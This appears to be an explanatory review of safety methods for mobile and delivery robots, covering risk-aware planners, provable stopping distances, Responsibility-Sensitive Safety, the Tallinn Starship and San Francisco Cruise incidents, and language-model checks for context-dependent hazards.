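The first part of the penalty falls with any reduction in risk. The second is so large that a candidate plan with a risk above 5% has almost no influence on the final plan. The final plan is a weighted average of all the candidates, one of which is always a full stop. The robot executes only the first command of this plan and then plans again.

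The researchers simulated a wheeled robot with a target speed of 2 m/s in a corridor 6 m wide. The planner predicted that people would keep walking at constant velocity, but the simulated pedestrians steered around each other and the robot. The results below are for 12 pedestrians, with 100 runs per planner.

| Planner | Reached the goal without a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Same sampling method, ignoring uncertainty | 43% | 19.0 s |
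| Frenét planner, picks the cheapest of a set of sampled paths | 74% | 22.3 s |
| Scenario-based planner with a chance constraint | 96% | 21.3 s |
| Trevisan and colleagues | 98% | 19.9 s |

Accounting for uncertainty prevented most of the collisions and added less than a second. The gap between 96% and 98% is only two runs in a hundred, so the main advantage over the scenario-based planner is speed. A real robot had no collisions in a test with five pedestrians, but the test lasted 65 seconds and relied on a motion-capture system to locate everyone. The estimated risk peaked at 5.4%, slightly above the limit.

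The planner cannot guarantee that its plan stays within the limit. When somebody stands directly ahead, some candidate paths pass on the left and others on the right, and their average may lead into the person. Trevisan and colleagues explain that replanning normally settles which side to take as the robot approaches. The planner also does not account for severity, so a brush at walking pace counts the same as a collision at full speed.

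### Whose harm counts

Total risk doesn't show how the risk is divided among people. Suppose a robot can take one of two routes past three bystanders. On the first, each bystander faces a risk of 3 per million. On the second, one faces a risk of 8 per million and the other two face none. The total is 9 per million on the first route and 8 per million on the second, so a planner that minimises the total chooses the second route and puts all the risk on one person.

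Geisslinger and colleagues calculate a separate risk for each road user and combine four principles in a weighted sum:

- The Bayes principle minimises the average risk, which selects the second route.
- Equality minimises the differences between people's risks, which selects the first.
- Maximin minimises the worst harm that anybody could suffer, however unlikely.
- Responsibility gives less weight to people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

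Each principle has awkward consequences when used alone. A planner can satisfy equality by raising everybody's risk to 8, and maximin can force a long detour to avoid a very unlikely harm. Responsibility seems hard to defend on a pavement, where the person who steps out without warning may be four years old. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for their life, and that software has limited information for telling them apart.

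They compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks, their planner substantially lowered those to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk stayed similar. In the accidents that occurred, however, the calculated harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under both planners. They attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They did not test responsibility, because the simulated traffic could not react to the car.

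All these risks come from the car's own estimates. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that a collision can be worse for one party than the other, and that other drivers may be less certain of what the car will do than the car is of them. A car in a blind spot may know that it has room to cut in, while the other driver has no warning. They define an egoistic cost J_e from the car's perspective, an altruistic cost J_a from the other road users' perspectives, and a collective cost that is the average of the two:

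J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective planner lowered the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3% compared with the egoistic one, and raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7%. The altruistic planner gave the worst overall result because it put the car at considerable risk. These figures measure the same kind of cost that the planner minimises, so they are not evidence of fewer injuries. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and the other vehicles did not react to the car.

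They also recount an objection from the philosophers Kirchmair and Paulo, who argue that the four-principle planner takes some of its principles out of context and that these may directly conflict in certain scenarios. A weighted sum still gives an answer in such cases, but the answer depends on the weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave to social consensus.

The dispute is narrower for a delivery robot because nobody is on board. Hardly anyone would defend an egoistic planner that protected the robot and its cargo at the expense of passers-by. People could still disagree about whether a lower total risk justifies concentrating risk on one bystander. Limiting each person's risk, then minimising the total within that limit, looks like a reasonable compromise.

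### Buying speed with injury

The main objection to a weighted sum is that it allows the robot to injure people if the gains elsewhere are large enough. Published reward functions suggest that designers often give harm far too little weight. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined nine of them and found that seven scored a car that crashes halfway to its destination higher than one that stays parked.

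The same paper then calculated how often a car could crash before each function would rate driving no better than staying parked. If G is the total score and p the chance of a successful trip, the break-even point is

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the US. Even the strictest allowed a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as such a driver. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply.

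Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points for a delivery, loses 100 for injuring somebody, and scores zero for staying in the depot. It then scores more on average by setting out, as long as it injures somebody on fewer than one trip in eleven. To lower that threshold to one trip in a million, the penalty has to be about 10 million points. A penalty of that size can stop a learning robot from ever moving, since its early attempts are clumsy. The paper suggests starting with a smaller penalty and raising it to its true value as the robot improves.

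Some engineers respond by setting a hard limit on risk. But if the planner's objective doesn't also penalise risk, nothing makes it reduce risk further once it is under the limit, so Trevisan and colleagues added the soft term. Their 5% limit also applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole trip can be much higher. When the scenario-based planner in their comparison found no plan within the limit, it braked, which made it take longer.

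Hard limits can also make a robot more cautious than intended. Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023) note in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* that planners with chance constraints often produce plans with far less risk than the limit allows. They instead run three planners at once, with risk limits of 5, 10 and 20%, and use the least cautious plan whose estimated risk is still under 5%. This recovers some of the lost speed, but makes safety depend more directly on the risk estimate.

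Geisslinger and colleagues strictly rank plans by four levels of validity, based partly on whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk. If any plans are fully valid, the planner chooses among them by weighing risk against speed and comfort. Otherwise, it minimises risk alone. Near the risk threshold, a tiny error in the estimate can rule out a good plan or admit a bad one. Below the threshold, the planner can still accept a higher risk of injury to go faster.

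So neither reply removes the trade-off, but outsiders can read a threshold and argue about it, which is difficult with a weight of 10 million points.

### Errors in the tails

All of these methods depend mostly on the tails of the predicted distribution. Suppose the true standard deviation in the earlier example is 0.75 m rather than the predicted 0.5 m.

| Distance from the pedestrian's expected position | Chance of contact as predicted (0.5 m) | True chance (0.75 m) |
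|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 |
| 2 m | 1 in 800 | 1 in 78 |
| 3 m | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 3,800 |

At 1 m, the error makes almost no difference. At 2 m, the true risk is ten times the estimate, and at 3 m it is nearly 800 times. A sensible planner keeps the robot at a distance, so most of the paths it compares lie where the estimate is worst. Severity multiplies the error, so a path with a tiny chance of a terrible collision can look excellent if that chance is underestimated. Path B would also lose its advantage over Path A if 3% of its collisions caused serious injury instead of 1%.

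Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a prediction is good enough. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) argues that reducing rare large errors can be useful even when the average barely improves, though it did not measure any effect on crashes. In *SAIL* (2026), which predicts how road traffic moves, errors generally grew with the risk of collision, since dangerous situations often involve people reacting to each other in complicated ways.

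Prediction software can also be overconfident. In their work on collective risk, Tolksdorf and colleagues found that their neural network often predicted physically impossible movements, with too much certainty about the first moments. They replaced those predictions with a simple model that assumes constant speed and turning. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) used product formulas like those above to calculate collision probabilities from driving systems' own predictions, and found that a separately trained monitor identified risky situations better than these probabilities did.

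CVaR offers some protection against errors in the predicted probabilities. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey, explains that CVaR can also be read as the worst average cost over a set of possible distributions. The set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as predicted. With α at 0.1, it covers underestimates of up to tenfold, which is roughly the error at 2 m in the table but far smaller than the error at 3 m.

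Designers can also widen the predicted distribution on purpose, but the robot then needs more room, and many pavements are too narrow to provide it. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 at any moment, the delivery robot has to stay about 2.0 m from a pedestrian's expected position if the standard deviation is 0.5 m, and 2.7 m if it is 0.75 m.

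## Stopping in time: fixed obstacles and moving ones

A planner that predicts where people will go can fail when they go somewhere else. A designer can instead assume only a top speed for everything nearby and keep the robot far enough away to stop in time, however those things move. Mitsch and colleagues worked out these distances for wheeled robots and proved them correct. The required distance depends heavily on whether the obstacle can move and on how the designer defines safety.

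### Four meanings of safe

| Property | What the robot must do | Assumption about others |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | Never touch an obstacle | Obstacles never move |
| Passive safety | Never touch an obstacle while the robot is moving | Nobody moves faster than a known top speed |
| Passive friendly safety | Also leave others enough room to stop before they hit it | Known top speed, reaction time and braking ability |
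| Passive orientation safety | Avoid everything it can see, and always be able to stop inside the area it can see | Known top speed, and anyone out of its sight keeps clear of it |

Passive safety allows a robot to stop in a cycle lane two metres in front of a fast bicycle, even though the cyclist cannot avoid hitting it. Passive friendly safety requires the robot to leave the cyclist enough room to stop, which prevents a collision if the cyclist notices the robot and brakes.

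Passive orientation safety is meant for robots that cannot see in every direction and that drive in places with a clear layout, such as road lanes. Under plain passive safety, a robot has to stop when somebody comes close behind it, even if driving on would widen the gap. Mitsch and colleagues think that stopping may be right among pedestrians but is unhelpful on a road.

### The distance to a fixed obstacle

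Suppose the delivery robot is heading straight for a parked bicycle. The formula uses four quantities:

- s is the robot's current speed.
- A is its maximum acceleration.
- b is the deceleration its brakes can achieve.
- ε is the longest time the robot can take to react, including delays in its sensors, computer and motors.

In the worst case, the robot has just decided to accelerate as hard as it can, and cannot change its mind for ε seconds.

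1. During the delay it covers εs + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of s + Aε.
2. It then brakes. Stopping from a speed u takes u/b seconds and u²/2b metres, so the robot covers another (s + Aε)²/2b.
3. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives

d_static = s²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εs)

The first term is the braking distance from the current speed. The second is the distance added by the delay, which consists of the distance the robot travels before braking and the extra braking distance it needs because it has sped up.

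With s = 1.5 m/s, A = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.2 s, the robot covers 0.32 m while speeding up to 1.7 m/s, then 0.72 m while braking, or about 1.04 m in total. If it reacted instantly, it would need only 0.56 m, so the delay accounts for nearly half the distance. Mitsch and colleagues based their controller on the dynamic window algorithm, a 1997 method that left this delay out.

The robot may accelerate or choose a new path only if the gap is larger than d_static. Otherwise it brakes along its present path, which it checked on an earlier pass through its control loop, so it never has to find an escape route in an emergency.

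### The distance to a moving obstacle

If the obstacle can move, it may come straight at the robot while the robot is stopping. The robot takes up to ε seconds to react and (s + Aε)/b seconds to brake, which is 1.05 seconds in the example. In that time, an obstacle with a top speed of V can cover a distance of V(ε + (s + Aε)/b). Adding this to the static distance gives

d_passive = s²/2b + Vs/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(s + V))

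The formula for moving obstacles adds the term Vs/b to the static formula and replaces εs with ε(s + V). The required distance is about 2.62 m for a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s and 7.34 m for a cyclist at 6 m/s. In the cyclist's case, the robot itself travels only 1.04 m of that distance.

Better brakes therefore help more with moving obstacles than with fixed ones. If the delivery robot could brake at 4 m/s² instead of 2, the distance for the cyclist would drop to 4.4 m. Halving the reaction time instead would reduce it only to 6.2 m.

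Poor brakes increase the distance the robot needs. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version for brakes that lose some of their strength, for example on slippery ground. If wet leaves halve the delivery robot's braking, it needs 4.6 m for the pedestrian instead of 2.62 m. An error in the robot's estimate of its own position is simpler to handle, because the designer adds the largest possible error to the distance.

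Some of the distance comes from assuming that the robot always accelerates as hard as it can. If it is only going to hold its speed, it can use its actual acceleration, zero, in place of A, which reduces the distance for the pedestrian to 2.29 m.

### Room for others to stop

For passive friendly safety, the robot needs an additional margin:

V²/2b₀ + τV

Here τ is the other party's longest reaction time, and b₀ is the weakest braking the robot assumes they will apply. They travel τV before braking and V²/2b₀ while braking. The table uses a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 3 m/s² for both pedestrian and cyclist.

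| Obstacle | Passive safety | Extra room | Passive friendly safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 1.5 m/s | 2.62 m | 1.88 m | 4.49 m |
| Cyclist at 6 m/s | 7.34 m | 12 m | 19.34 m |

Mitsch and colleagues had to prove both that the robot leaves the other party room to stop and that the other party can stop within it. They assume the other party brakes in a straight line, since a robot at a junction should not force a car to swerve into another lane. This room must also exist before the robot sets off, because otherwise someone may already be too close to avoid a collision.

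For passive orientation safety, the robot needs the passive distance only from obstacles it can see. But it must also be able to stop before it turns into an area it could not see when it chose the turn:

γ|r| > d_static

where γ is the width of its field of view in radians and r is the radius of the turn. With a 90-degree view, the delivery robot at 1.5 m/s may not turn more tightly than a radius of 0.66 m. To go round a sharper corner, it has to slow down.

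### Machine-checked proofs about a model

Mitsch and colleagues modelled the robot and its surroundings mathematically as a hybrid system, in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments while objects move continuously. They then used KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of a proof about such systems.

The proof of passive safety relies on the condition that whenever the robot is moving, its distance from every obstacle is greater than s²/2b + Vs/b, the room it needs if it brakes immediately. The condition holds at the start because the robot is standing still. The proof shows that if the condition holds before a pass through the control loop, it also holds afterwards, so it always holds. The researchers supplied a 12-line script, and KeYmaera X filled in nearly 52,000 steps in about four and a half minutes.

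The result covers every value of the speeds, delays and braking strengths, and every movement that stays below V, including sudden turns. No number of simulations could cover all of those. But the result applies to a real robot only as far as the model describes that robot. The proof does not cover a jogger who runs at 3 m/s past a robot programmed with V = 1.5 m/s. The robots in the basic models also drive only forwards, whereas the Starship robot in Arizona was reversing when it knocked a woman down.

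Mitsch and colleagues therefore add a monitor that runs on the robot and compares successive measurements with the model. If somebody moves faster than V, or the control software commands an acceleration that the proof does not allow, the monitor triggers a fallback such as a stop. This works well for a bad command, because the monitor can catch it before the wheels respond. A runner is harder to handle, because the robot may detect the excessive speed only when the gap is already too small.

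### Why cautious robots freeze

A robot has to drive much more slowly to leave the extra distance that moving obstacles require. Mitsch and colleagues describe a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.05 seconds. At 1.25 m from a fixed obstacle, it may travel at 1.48 m/s. If the obstacle can move at 1 m/s, the limit drops to 0.77 m/s. In a doorway with 0.25 m of clearance, the limit is 0.61 m/s for a fixed obstacle and 0.12 m/s for a moving one.

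Another of their robots may not enter the doorway at all. It accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 seconds, but the people around it can move at 2 m/s. If it set off, it would need 0.2 seconds to stop, and a person could move 0.4 m in that time.

The delivery robot has the same problem. Its speed limit is about 1.1 m/s when a pedestrian is 2 m away, 0.45 m/s at 1 m and 0.02 m/s at 0.5 m. When a cyclist is 2 m away, the limit is close to zero. On a crowded pavement, somebody is nearly always within 0.5 m, so the robot stands still until the crowd has gone, which is one cause of the freezing robot problem.

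Part of the excess caution is easy to remove. The basic formula is based on a box around the robot rather than the path it will take, so a robot driving in a tiny circle needs as much room as one driving straight. Mitsch and colleagues proved a version that measures the distance to the path, and another that uses a separate top speed for each obstacle, so that a robot can keep 2.62 m from pedestrians and 7.34 m only from cyclists. The robot then has to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists, and it could easily misclassify a child on a scooter.

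The deeper cause is the assumption that anybody may turn and charge at the robot at any moment, though hardly anyone does. Engineers have three main ways to replace this assumption with a more realistic one, and each weakens the guarantee.

With probabilistic prediction, the robot ignores very unlikely movements, usually through a chance constraint. Mitsch and colleagues note that their formulas can also be used this way if V is taken from the measured spread of people's speeds. If speeds follow a bell curve and V is two standard deviations above the average, about one person in 44 still moves faster than V. The robot is then safe only with a certain probability, and the accuracy of that probability depends on the accuracy of the measurements.

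Another option is to design the robot to expect people to make way. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause argued in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010) that better prediction of each person separately would not solve the problem, because in a dense enough crowd every path is blocked even with perfect predictions. People get through because each gives way a little, so Trautman and Krause had the robot predict its own movement and everyone else's together.

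This seems right as a description of crowds, and a robot that ignores it will get stuck. But relying on it means driving towards a gap that does not exist yet. Somebody looking at a phone may not make room, and a blind person or someone on crutches may be unable to. It is also somewhat unfair for a robot to rely on bystanders to step aside when they get nothing from its delivery. A reasonable compromise is to let the robot move slowly towards where it expects a gap, but only while it can still stop in time if nobody moves.

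### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The third way is to write down what each party owes the others. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed for driverless cars in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). In plain words, its five rules are:

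- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Give way even to drivers who take priority when it is not theirs.
- Be careful where you cannot see well.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

RSS turns these rules into distances. For one vehicle following another, the minimum gap is

d_follow = d_static − v_f²/2b_f

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_f is the speed of the vehicle in front and b_f is the hardest it could brake. The first part is the same stopping distance as before. The second is the distance that the vehicle in front still covers, even if it brakes as hard as it can.

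Suppose the delivery robot follows another one at 1.5 m/s, and the one in front can brake at no more than 4 m/s². The minimum gap is then 0.76 m, compared with 2.62 m for passive safety. Nearly all of the reduction comes from assuming that the robot in front will not turn round and drive back.

If a car gets closer than the minimum gap, it must brake at a stated rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if everybody follows the rules. If somebody breaks them, a collision may happen, but RSS can be used to identify who was responsible.

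This seems a good trade-off for roads, where drivers have licences and lanes and mostly agree on who goes first. None of this holds on pavements. If a pedestrian stops almost dead, the subtraction no longer applies and the robot again needs at least 1.04 m. Pedestrians are also free to turn round. A delivery robot could sensibly use such rules for cyclists in a marked lane or for other robots, while keeping to passive safety around pedestrians.

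Designers also need a source for the numbers in the rules. If they assume that other drivers never brake harder than 4 m/s² and one brakes at 8 m/s², the gap is too short even though the robot followed the rules. A more cautious assumption brings back some of the freezing.

### When in doubt, stop: Tallinn

Many robots have a rule to stop in situations that their designers did not foresee. When driverless buses began running in Tallinn in 2017, Talvo Rüütelmaa, a city traffic official, explained the rule in *GALLERY*, from Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR: "if it has any doubts, it will come to a stop". Each bus also had a person on board with a stop button.

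Nine years later, at about 6 pm on 26 October 2026, a Starship delivery robot in the same city entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light where Luise and Tehnika streets meet. This was the accident that injured up to nine bus passengers. The parties disagree about what happened afterwards.

Tallinn Transport, the municipal company that runs the bus, said that the driver saw the robot approaching and braked suddenly. Andrei Novikov, a member of the company's board, said that the robot drove away after the collision and that the police must establish why. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) also reports that the robot left before the police arrived. The company said that leaving the scene may be an offence, according to *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026).

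Starship denies that the robot fled. According to The Machine Record, the company's telemetry showed that the robot went to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's chief operating officer, gave a slightly different order of events. He said the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes, contacted the support team and then left the road, according to 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), a Chinese account of his comments.

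Aaviksoo blamed the evening light, an illuminated billboard behind the traffic light, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. He also said the robot's light sensor had not worked properly. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

If this explanation is correct, the rule "when in doubt, stop" would not have prevented the accident, because the software misread the signal without registering any uncertainty, and the robot started to cross. The rule would have helped only if the software had registered that the signal was hard to read and the robot had then stopped at the kerb, since stopping halfway across would have left it in front of the bus.

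Passive safety would not have helped either. A robot meets that definition even if it stops on the crossing just before the bus arrives. Passive friendly safety comes closer, but the usual choice of b₀ would be wrong here. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 1 second and emergency braking of 5 m/s², a bus needs about 33 m to stop. That distance is enough to save the robot, but emergency braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. For the driver to brake at a gentler 1.5 m/s², the robot has to leave the bus about 78 m.

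A robot that checked for this much room before leaving the kerb would have had a second safeguard, independent of the traffic light. It would need sensors that can detect a bus 78 m away in the dark, and it might wait a long time at a busy junction.

### Moving again: San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The car braked hard but hit her, and came to a stop. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to about 7 mph (11 km/h).

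Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month to change their behaviour after a collision. It explained in the recall notice that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and had therefore made the car pull over instead of staying where it was. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate, reached the same conclusion. It also found that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

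Pulling over is a reasonable fallback, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. But in this case the software pulled the car over without having located the woman. Staying put would have prevented the dragging, although not the original impact.

Cruise and its regulators also disagreed about what the company had disclosed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, said the company had at first shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the department the full video the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to review its conduct, found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but had trouble with their internet connection, and had not pointed out the dragging. In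 November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors to submitting a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The two cases suggest different rules for a delivery robot before and after a collision. Before a collision, the robot should stop where others have room to avoid it, which on a crossing usually means at the kerb. After a collision, it should stay still until its sensors or a remote operator can confirm that nobody is underneath or caught on it, and only then clear the road. A robot waiting in a traffic lane during this check needs lights and a warning signal to avoid causing another accident.

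## Hazards that depend on context in open environments

Stopping distances keep a robot from running into people, but many harms involve no collision. Suppose a delivery robot opens its lid on a doorstep where a toddler is playing, and a bottle of drain cleaner lies on top of the groceries. The toddler could grab the bottle, yet the robot passes every check on distance and force because it is standing still and has touched nobody.

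In an open environment, nobody can list every hazard that depends on context beforehand. A home with 200 kinds of object has 19,900 possible pairs, nearly all of them harmless. A blanket and a heater are dangerous together only if the blanket is lying on the heater and the heater is running or might come on later.

### From physical to semantic safety

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) describes physical safety as avoiding unsafe physical states, such as being too close to a person to stop. Semantic safety means respecting common-sense limits that depend on what things are and mean. For example, a robot should keep peanuts away from people who are allergic to them, cut up a blueberry before giving it to a one-year-old, and never drape a blanket over a heater.

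Hazards can be placed on a range, with no sharp line between physical hazards and those that depend on context. Their position depends on how much context is needed to judge them and how long the harm takes to arrive. A collision is at the physical end because positions and speeds are enough to predict it, and the injury is immediate. A blanket left where it could catch fire is near the other end, because the same blanket is harmless on a bed and the fire may start long after the robot has left the room.

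The delay matters because most robots fall back on stopping. Stopping after putting the blanket on the heater does not prevent the fire. The robot has to remove the blanket or avoid putting it there in the first place.

Engineers can prove results about collisions because they can write down the state of the system. For the delivery robot, the state is the positions and speeds of the robot and the people around it. For the blanket, it would also have to include the blanket's material, whether the heater is on and whether it has a timer. The blueberry needs different variables, such as the child's age. Each variable also needs a rule for how it can change. A top speed is enough for a pedestrian, but no similar bound exists for whether somebody will turn on the heater. Sinha and colleagues call it extremely challenging to define a state space that covers both kinds of safety, and consider it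 infeasible to list every semantic limit. They leave open whether one set of methods can handle the whole range.

Researchers have turned to large models trained on text and images because these models contain a good deal of common-sense knowledge. Such a model can mark where the robot may drive, check a command before the robot starts, or apply written rules when choosing the robot's actions.

### Limits inferred from the scene

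Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, built a system called CORE for robots that enter a place without a map or a list of its hazards. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, receives the camera image and lists safe and unsafe regions. It describes each region by a kind of object and one of four relations: on, near, around or between. For a wet-floor sign, it should mark the area around the sign as unsafe.
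2. A second model finds the pixels that belong to each object, and the software marks the regions in the image. With "between", a row of traffic cones becomes a barrier.
3. The software uses depth measurements to transfer these regions to a floor map with 20 cm cells. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the observations of it were safe.
4. A safety filter, which changes a proposed command as little as needed to keep the robot within its limits, keeps the robot inside the safe cells.

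Researchers ran 60 trials in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of them, the robot's planned route was harmless. In the other half, the route broke a limit that ordinary obstacle avoidance would miss, for example by passing between cones, too near a forklift or over grass beside a pavement.

| Source of the limits | Harmless routes completed | Unsafe routes prevented |
|---|---|---|
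| Correct limits, supplied by the researchers | 100% | 97% |
| CORE | 97% | 93% |
| Rules written by a language model before the trial | 93% | 17% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

The third row is the best evidence that lists written in advance fail in open environments. The language model had the same instructions as CORE but had not seen the place, so it wrote generic rules. These worked only in obvious cases, such as prominent warning signs. The zero in the last row is less informative because the researchers chose routes on which avoiding obstacles was not enough.

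CORE succeeded in 87% of 30 trials on a real four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory. Most of the failures occurred because limits were in the wrong place on the map or the software misidentified objects. The filter enforced every correctly mapped limit in both sets of trials, so better mathematics in the filter would not have helped.

Ravichandran and colleagues also calculate that the robot will stay out of unsafe regions on at least 90% of its journeys, if their estimate of how often the model detects hazards is right. That guarantee is far too weak for a delivery robot that makes thousands of trips, even though most robots that stray past a row of cones will hurt nobody.

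### Checking a command before the robot starts

A floor map can't express a rule about which cup to hand to which child. For this kind of hazard, the software can examine the command itself. Obi and colleagues' system, SafeGate, has a language model examine each command three times: on its own, then with a description of the scene, and then with what is known about the person the robot is serving. Each time, the model looks for four kinds of hazard:

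- physical, such as burns and cuts
- psychological, such as fear or loss of privacy
- operational, where the task exceeds what the robot can safely do
- consequential, where the action goes well but leaves something dangerous behind, like the blanket on the heater

The model must also list any unknowns, such as the person's age. Ordinary software with fixed rules then rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, as when somebody tells the robot to throw a knife at a person. It refers the command back to a human if critical information is missing or a hazard matches nothing in a library of hand-written templates. Otherwise it authorises the command and compiles the matching templates into conditions for the task. Some must hold throughout, others must hold before a particular action, and others halt the robot as soon as they are met.

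This is a sensible way to handle an incomplete library, because an unlisted hazard leads to a question instead of a guess. But it works only if the language model has identified the hazard. If the model overlooks the drain cleaner, the software finds no missing template and authorises the delivery.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two language models used alone and two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check robot plans against constraints. The test had 230 commands, some safe, some unsafe and some ambiguous.

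| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands referred back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | not possible |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | not possible |

SafeGate clearly has the best balance between safe and unsafe commands. With 100 unsafe commands in the test, though, accepting none of them is still compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3%. SafeGate's results in the last column are more worrying, because it decided most of the ambiguous cases without asking anyone, while GPT-4o asked much more often.

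In a further test with 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, SafeGate blocked all 30 and RoboGuard blocked two. A system that refused every command would also have blocked all 30, so this test does not measure needless refusals. The researchers' results from a real robot are only qualitative.

Conditions can change after a safety check. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that systems that block unsafe actions during a task struggle when the instruction is harmless but a risk emerges along the way, and that blocking an action also aborts the task. A robot that stops halfway through cooking, for example, leaves the pan on the stove.

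### Written rules for the robot's model

A robot constitution is a list of plain-language rules that engineers add to the start of every request to the robot's model. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind automatically generated such rules, along with a set of test questions called the ASIMOV benchmark, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*.

One study of hazards that depend on context began with ordinary pictures from robots and from people wearing head-mounted cameras. A vision-language model proposed a dangerous change to each picture, such as adding a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then invented situations to go with the new picture, wrote good and bad instructions for each, and drafted rules that would prevent the bad ones. One of these rules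 forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

For another part of the benchmark, a model turned injury reports from about 100 US hospitals into short scenes. In one, a school custodian has mopped a hallway just before students change classes, and can either put up warning signs or leave the floor unmarked.

The model under test judges instructions without moving a robot. It decides whether an instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The model's score is the share of its judgements that match those of human raters.

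Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time without a constitution, 85.1% with Asimov's three laws and 87.7% with the best generated constitution. Since the question without a constitution was vaguer, even this small gain may overstate the benefit. Constitutions helped far more when the researchers told the model to swap good and bad, which cut agreement to 33.6% without a constitution but only to 80.9% with the best one. Constitutions therefore seem most useful as protection against a model whose judgement has gone wrong.

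The best constitution is about 300,000 characters long, the length of a short novel. It slows the model down, and few people would read it closely enough to find its mistakes. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters did nearly as well.

Much of the extra length comes from amendments. A language model looks for a case in which a rule gives a bad result, then adds an exception. Asimov's first law, for instance, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm. The robot then has to weigh one harm against another, which the original law did not require. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no perfect constitution exists, and that a model always needs common sense to interpret its rules.

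### Naming a hazard and avoiding it

A high score on such questions is reassuring only if a model that can name a hazard will also avoid it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. In its second version of ASIMOV, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. The best scores fell to 74% when the models had to judge how a proposed action would affect the risk.

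The researchers also showed models a picture and a rule about the robot's own body, for example that it cannot lift more than 20 kg, and asked them to point to objects the robot could handle. The models broke the rule in 38.6 to 75% of cases. These rates combine errors in applying the rule with errors in judging the picture, because a model may apply the rule correctly but misjudge the weight of a box. Some of these errors seem fixable. After the researchers trained one robotics model on only 200 examples, it broke the rules less often than every major model they tested.

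Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's latest reasoning model for robots follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can both recognise a hazard and respond to it in the same case. The benchmark has 1,632 tasks, based on single images or short sequences taken from AI-generated videos. A model must choose a type of response, explain the risk and propose a suitable next step. Depending on the task, the right response may be to go ahead, refuse, ask a question, take precautions, recover from a failure or call a human.

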